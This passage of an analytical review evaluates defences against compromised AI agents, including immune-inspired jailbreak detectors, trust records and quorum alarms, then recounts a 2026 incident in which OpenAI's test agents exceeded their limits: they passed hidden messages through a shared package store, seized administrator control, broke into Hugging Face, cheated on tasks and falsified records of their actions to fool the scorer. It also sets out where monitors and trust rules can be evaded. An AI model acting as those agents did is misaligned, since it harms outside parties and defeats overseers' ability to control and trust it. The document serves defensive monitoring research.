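Old evidence never expires in the trust record, a weakness that Darabi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each safe assessment adds 0.95 to a peer's good record and 0.05 to its bad record, each dangerous one does the reverse, and both records start at 1. Trust is the good record divided by the total. After 100 safe assessments it is 0.94, and ten dangerous ones lower it only to 0.86. It takes 100 dangerous assessments to lower it to 0.5, and a sleeper agent could do a lot of harm in that time.

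### Does immune memory improve detection?

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, built a guard that remembers attacks, called MAAG. It examines prompts sent to a language model and doesn't monitor agents, although it uses two agents to do its work. The guard works in three stages:

1. It extracts the model's internal activations for the prompt and compares them with the most similar stored examples of attacks and harmless prompts. The closer group determines a provisional label.
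2. One agent drafts a response. A second agent checks whether the draft refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, taking the provisional label into account, and asks for another draft if necessary.
3. The guard adds useful new examples to its memory.

This resembles a cascade, except that the agents, as described, routinely check the memory's verdict instead of letting the first stage settle the easy cases. MAAG's reported cost was 2.94, compared with 0.75 for Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text. A screen that settled most cases early should have kept the cost much lower.

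On six kinds of attack, MAAG's average recall was between 70% and 93%, depending on the model it protected. Llama Guard's was between 44% and 70%. This comparison appears to include only attacks, so it gives no false-positive rate. Leng and colleagues tested harmless prompts separately and reported few false alarms.

They also tested MAAG without each of its first two stages, using GPT-4o mini for the agents. The table gives recall for each attack.

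| Attack | Memory without agents | Agents without memory comparison | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised nonsense suffix) | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| AutoDAN (automated search for prompts) | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| PAIR (prompts refined by another model) | 72% | 57% | 76% |
| DrAttack (request split into harmless parts) | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Base64 (request in an encoded form) | 0% | 88% | 60% |
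| Zulu (request translated into Zulu) | 3% | 16% | 19% |
| Average | 50% | 71% | 70% |

Leng and colleagues conclude that both stages, the memory comparison and the agents, are indispensable. Their results support this for the agents, but on average the full system did no better than the agents alone. The memory comparison helped considerably against PAIR but hurt detection of Base64-encoded attacks, none of which it recognised. The agents may have relied on its incorrect "harmless" labels. If so, an operator could improve the system by withholding the memory comparison's labels from the agents, which would make the two stages' errors more independent.

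Memory did better in another experiment, where attackers made repeated attempts over ten rounds. Detection improved when MAAG could update its memory and stayed about the same when it couldn't. This is good evidence for storing confirmed attacks, but antivirus software has done that for decades without a design based on B cells.

### Perfect scores on simulated agents

Banu's *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* describes software with three layers of defence. Text patterns reject familiar attacks, labels record where each message came from, and a statistical monitor compares each agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. The monitor flags an agent only if its behaviour is abnormal and there is a second signal, such as a failed test question, a flag from an operator or a repeated anomaly. A repeated anomaly is weak confirmation because the same harmless cause can recur.

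The labels offer a firmer guarantee. Software assigns them according to the channel a message arrives through, so no wording in the message can change them. If a hotel's web page contains an instruction to pay for a suite, the system can refuse to treat it as authorisation. But the default setting trusts tool output most, so the operator must make sure that a web page isn't trusted just because a tool fetched it. Banu also points out that an untrusted message can still confuse an agent. The page could influence which hotel the planner recommends, even if it couldn't authorise the payment.

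In tests, the statistical monitor detected every compromised agent and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless cases. Banu simulated the agents as sets of statistics, such as response times and vocabulary patterns, and shifted these to represent an attack. He presents the results as a check that the software works as designed and does better than chance. He also reports that detection of injected instructions in his other experiments had high precision but low recall, which suggests that real attacks are considerably harder to detect.

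Very small tests are another reason for caution. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026) describes a detector for web browser threats, with an innate and an adaptive part, and tests it on eight scenarios, two of them harmless. A detector that flagged 20% of harmless pages would have a 64% chance of flagging neither of the two.

### A biological alarm against simpler rules

The most useful test compares biological mechanisms with simpler ones. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) studied an alarm based on quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a chemical and change their behaviour when enough of it builds up. In the simulation, each agent releases a signal in proportion to its suspicion, and half of the signal disappears every five time steps. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 10 × ln(N), where N is the number of agents.

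Banu assumes that healthy agents have an average suspicion of about 0.15 and compromised ones about 0.80. This is convenient, but an attacker who controls an agent could make it report a low score. He compared the alarm with two rules that count an agent as suspicious if its score is above 0.5. The table covers 20 agents, four of them compromised. The last row follows from the same assumptions but isn't from his experiments.

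| Rule | Time steps with an attack flagged | Clean time steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent is suspicious | 100% | 18% |
| At least half are suspicious | 0% | 0% |
| Quorum-sensing alarm | 75% | 0% |
| At least three are suspicious (calculated) | Over 99% | About 0.1% |

Banu concludes that the biological alarm strikes a balance that neither simpler rule can match. That is true of the two rules he tested, but one of them required half of the agents to be suspicious, which could hardly work when only four of 20 are compromised. Requiring three would catch almost every attack immediately, with about one false alarm in 1,000 steps, and would be much easier to explain to an operator than the biological alarm.

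The alarm seems to miss some steps because its signal takes time to build up. Each step retains 87% of the earlier signal, so the total eventually settles at about 7.7 times what the agents release in one step. With eight of 20 agents compromised, it would settle at about 64, but it doesn't pass the threshold of 30 until the fifth step. The experiments appear to last 30 steps, so missing the first four would give a detection rate of 26/30, or 87%, which is the figure Banu reports.

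The same calculation shows a more serious problem in small systems. If one of five agents were compromised, the signal would settle at about 11, below the threshold of 16, so the alarm would almost never sound, however long the attack lasted. Banu tested groups of this size, but the selected results in his paper cover only groups of 10 and 20. An operator could lower the threshold, but this undermines his argument that the biological design works because of its structure, without fine adjustment.

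### The case for immune-inspired designs

The strongest defence of these designs is that some of their ideas are useful regardless of where they came from. The best supported is requiring two kinds of evidence, which removed most of tlr's false alarms. Banu found something similar when trying to detect stuck agents. A simple detector that looked only for repetitive messages wrongly flagged 98% of the steps in which an agent was settling confidently on an answer. A version that also required the agent to be uncertain flagged none of them. However, it detected only 57% of cases in which an agent repeated the same message exactly, compared with the simple detector's 94%, so an operator might want to run both.

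Memory is useful too, if the stored examples are correct and the system can remove them when they cause false alarms. Removal matters because stored examples can come to resemble normal behaviour, as the memory of worn sensors gradually did in O'Keeffe's robots.

Decentralization lets a defence keep working after an attacker disables part of it. It also lets agents pool more observations than any one of them could make, as the improvement from gossip suggests. But Darabi and colleagues' gossip rule gives a peer's opinions the same weight however little the agent trusts that peer. If an agent rates its trust in the planner at 0.9 and exchanges opinions with a liar who rates the planner at 0, equal averaging lowers the agent's rating to 0.45. The researchers leave such coordinated attacks to future work. Scoring each reporter's reliability, as Ye and Steinhardt did, would be an obvious improvement.

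Banu argues that biology helps most when it suggests a firm rule that software can enforce, and much less when it suggests a clever way to process information. His checks on stored data restored corrupted data in every trial, while methods based on evolution were no better at designing agent systems than making random changes and keeping the best results. The negative result makes his argument more credible, although restoring data from a known good copy is also standard in ordinary software.

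Biology can be a good source of ideas, but it is not evidence that those ideas work. An ordinary detection cascade can also require a second kind of evidence before it isolates an agent, store confirmed attacks and run detectors in several places. A fair test would give the immune-inspired design and the ordinary cascade the same information and computation, then compare how many attacks each misses and how many harmless agents each stops.

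## How quickly have misbehaving agents been caught in real cases?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut it off within about two and a half days. OpenAI took nine days to find out that the agents were its own. The case is unusually well documented, and the records show several earlier points when someone could have stopped the agents.

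The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages in an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were from this unsolved group. Some agents then went to Hugging Face to look for material about the test.

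The table covers four episodes from that report. For the attack on Hugging Face, it also draws on Hugging Face's account.

| What the agents did | Began | Who noticed | First clear signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another | 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | Staff saw the messages | About two weeks |
| Took administrator control of the software store | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | The store stopped working | Nine days |
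| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Several security signals combined | Up to two and a half days |
| Took control of the store again | 13 July | OpenAI, 19 July | Unusual account activity | Six days |

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had an earlier warning about the second episode than the table suggests. On 27 June, one day after the agents took control of the store, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, and the agents kept their access for eight more days.

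The detector worked in this case, but the people who read the alert misjudged it. Their mistake is easier to understand in a hacking test, where scanning a network may look like part of the assignment. Snowflake's reviewers had a similar difficulty because most of the sessions its detector flagged were authorised work.

The agents were detected only after they overloaded the store, which failed late on 4 July. Responders found the unauthorised administrator account the next day, took the store offline and removed the agents' access. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board in the rebuilt store. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the first board. They had fixed the flaw in the software without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for ways to communicate.

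Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. That seems fair, although important warnings are easier to pick out afterwards. OpenAI's report doesn't say how many other alerts the same staff received in May and June, so it's hard to judge how much these should have stood out.

### Nine days to connect two investigations

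Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's system for sorting security data with a language model detected the attack from a combination of signals. But *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze of a later and more detailed account, reports that the company's tools failed to connect those signals or raise their priority during the attack. Both accounts could be true if the system connected the signals late. The breach also ran from a Saturday to a Monday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

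Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the attack.

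OpenAI therefore discovered its role partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the breach of Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. Hugging Face might still have traced the agents to OpenAI, because its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's software store.

Even after the alert, responders were slow compared with the agents. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. At Hugging Face, they had gone from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several computer clusters in under 13 hours, so a team that reviewed its alerts once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

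### What the logs contained

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' records from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

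The agents' written reasoning was often incriminating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group. A monitor that read each agent's reasoning would have found plenty to flag, so it is hard to accept Arora's view that none of the 700 looked suspicious individually, though they may have looked harmless to a monitor that checked only network traffic. OpenAI recorded the reasoning, but it had mainly monitored the reasoning of agents that write code for its staff, and had done much less of this monitoring in research tests like this one.

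A monitor could have discovered the attack even if it missed most of the attackers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 30,000, a detector that caught 10% of the 700 attackers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would have flagged 70 attackers and about 29 harmless agents, so roughly 70% of its flags would have been correct. A real detector might raise more false alarms, since even well-behaved agents in a hacking test do suspicious things. But finding one attacker could have led investigators to the message board and then to the others.

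Detectors based on communication graphs would have worked poorly for a different reason. The agents exchanged no messages through permitted channels, so a graph built from those channels would have had no edges. OpenAI could have learned more by monitoring the store the agents shared.

That part of the store held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to the message board. From a sample of the rest, Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% came from attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks and that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. A simple count of new entries per hour might have revealed the problem if OpenAI had had a baseline from before the cheating began. A baseline learned in July would have included the cheating as normal activity.

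### Sorting the records afterwards

The investigators first had to separate the messages from everything else in the store, which was fairly easy because the agents began nearly all of their messages with the same two letters. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of about 6,000 files. They also identified about 63,000 separate messages. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what each agent had thought and done, although most seem to lack a small part of the agent's activity. The company had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. To check that this search had found the right agents, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages.

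Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they spent about $400,000 in computing credits provided by the company, or roughly $300 per transcript. A routine monitor would cost less because it wouldn't need to keep rereading the same records to answer new questions. At $300 each, examining every one of 30,000 agents would cost $9 million, which is a good reason to screen them first.

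The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one didn't make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice for the analysis in one respect, because about 5% of the attacking agents also ran on it. A second model from another company would have provided a more independent check. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but aren't confident that they would have detected it.

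In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of their actions or the results. The cases that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors rely on. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the company means different attempts or different logs. A detector that relies on an agent's record of its own actions should check it against a second record that the agent can't change.

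Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse in its investigation. The safeguards on the commercial language models it tried first blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. According to noze, simple text searches recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their data.

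### Would the new monitoring have been faster?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The monitors examine an agent's reasoning, its individual actions and whole sequences of actions, which SentinelAgent's path checks also examine.

OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. Under this rule, the default on 27 June would have been to pause the test, whereas the staff who received the alert apparently needed a reason to stop it. The change makes sense, because pausing a test for a few hours does far less harm than a breach. Even a fairly low probability of misbehaviour is then enough to justify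 a pause, according to the earlier formula for responding to flags.

In July, the first alert that led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face came eight days after the agents' breach began. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence than a test on new incidents. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. A monitor that paged someone for every suspicious action in a hacking test would have caught these agents, but staff might soon have stopped reading its alerts.

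The monitor also depends on agents continuing to reason openly. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. They don't know why, but one possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so the models never learned to disguise it from readers. If future agents learn to hide their aims in their reasoning, monitors will have to rely more on the agents' actions.

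OpenAI also tested a safeguard already available to its customers, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, the safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Reviewing actions beforehand could have prevented some of the damage that even a 30-minute alert would have allowed.

### The cases nobody has found

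Other disclosures suggest that nine days is not an especially long delay. OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, a delay of between one and three months. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models that dated back to April. The earliest breach therefore took up to four months to become public, though Anthropic may have detected it some time before announcing it.

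Any average of detection delays will probably be too low. Suppose ten incidents begin on 1 June, and companies discover five after a week and the other five after a year. In October, the public record will contain only the first five, with an average delay of one week, although the true average is about six months. Incidents that nobody discovers never enter the average.

The known cases are ones that someone was likely to notice. The agents at OpenAI crashed a service and attacked a company that had its own security team. They also used an account on another company's storage service to hold files from 9 to 13 July, which was much less conspicuous. OpenAI and Hugging Face found that account while investigating the attack, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention any warning from the account's owner. A small business in that position might never have found out.

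Most of the detailed evidence comes from tests and training at a few AI companies, which differ from ordinary workplaces in ways that could make misbehaviour either more or less common. The main model in the July attack was an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and it ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its normal instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. But an ordinary business may not keep its agents' reasoning or have anyone to read it, so it could take longer to notice misbehaviour.

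Independent checks are still rare and limited. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. Their agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. The detection times at OpenAI therefore rest mainly on the company's own account, although Hugging Face's records support part of it. Wijk and colleagues also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

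METR has called for broader investigations after such incidents that would also trace the behaviour back to its causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. These investigations would cover only incidents that someone had already noticed. To estimate how many go unnoticed, outside researchers would need to examine a random sample of agent records from ordinary businesses, including records that no detector had flagged. The closest published equivalent is Snowflake's review of its own staff's sessions, which the company did to check its own detector.
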